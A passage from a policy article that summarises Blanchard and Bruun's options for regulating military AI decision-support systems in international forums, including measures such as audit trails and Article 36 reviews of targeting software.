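One option Blanchard and Bruun describe is to add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, which would let states draw on ten years of debate about people and machines in targeting. But the CCW group has mostly avoided rules about particular technologies. Some definitions of autonomous weapons are broad enough to include landmines, and the group has said little about training data or language models. It also deals mainly with the moment of attack, whereas decision support can affect the choice of goals, the target list, the strike and the damage assessment. Another drawback after November is that anything added to those talks is subject to the same vetoes.

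A process devoted to decision support could cover all of this, along with matters that the weapons talks have neglected. Targeting software, for example, may depend on the mass collection of phone and location data, which raises questions of human rights law as well as the law of war. Such a process would take years to establish and could produce rules that conflict with those for weapons. The Patriot air-defence system, like the Phalanx gun, has manual and automatic modes, so an operator could move a battery from one set of rules to the other by changing its mode.

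States could also leave the subject to the broad discussions at the UN and the summits. This is the easiest course politically, but also the most likely to produce statements about responsibility that no inspector could use. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that states consider a dedicated process, though they think the similarities and differences between the two kinds of system could justify any of these approaches.

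The researchers list measures from the weapons debate that already have wide agreement and would suit decision support equally well, including a responsible chain of command, audit trails and ways to investigate harmful incidents. States can keep audit trails before diplomats settle what "control" means. A state that has joined Additional Protocol I could also start reviewing its targeting software under Article 36 now, without waiting for agreement in Geneva.
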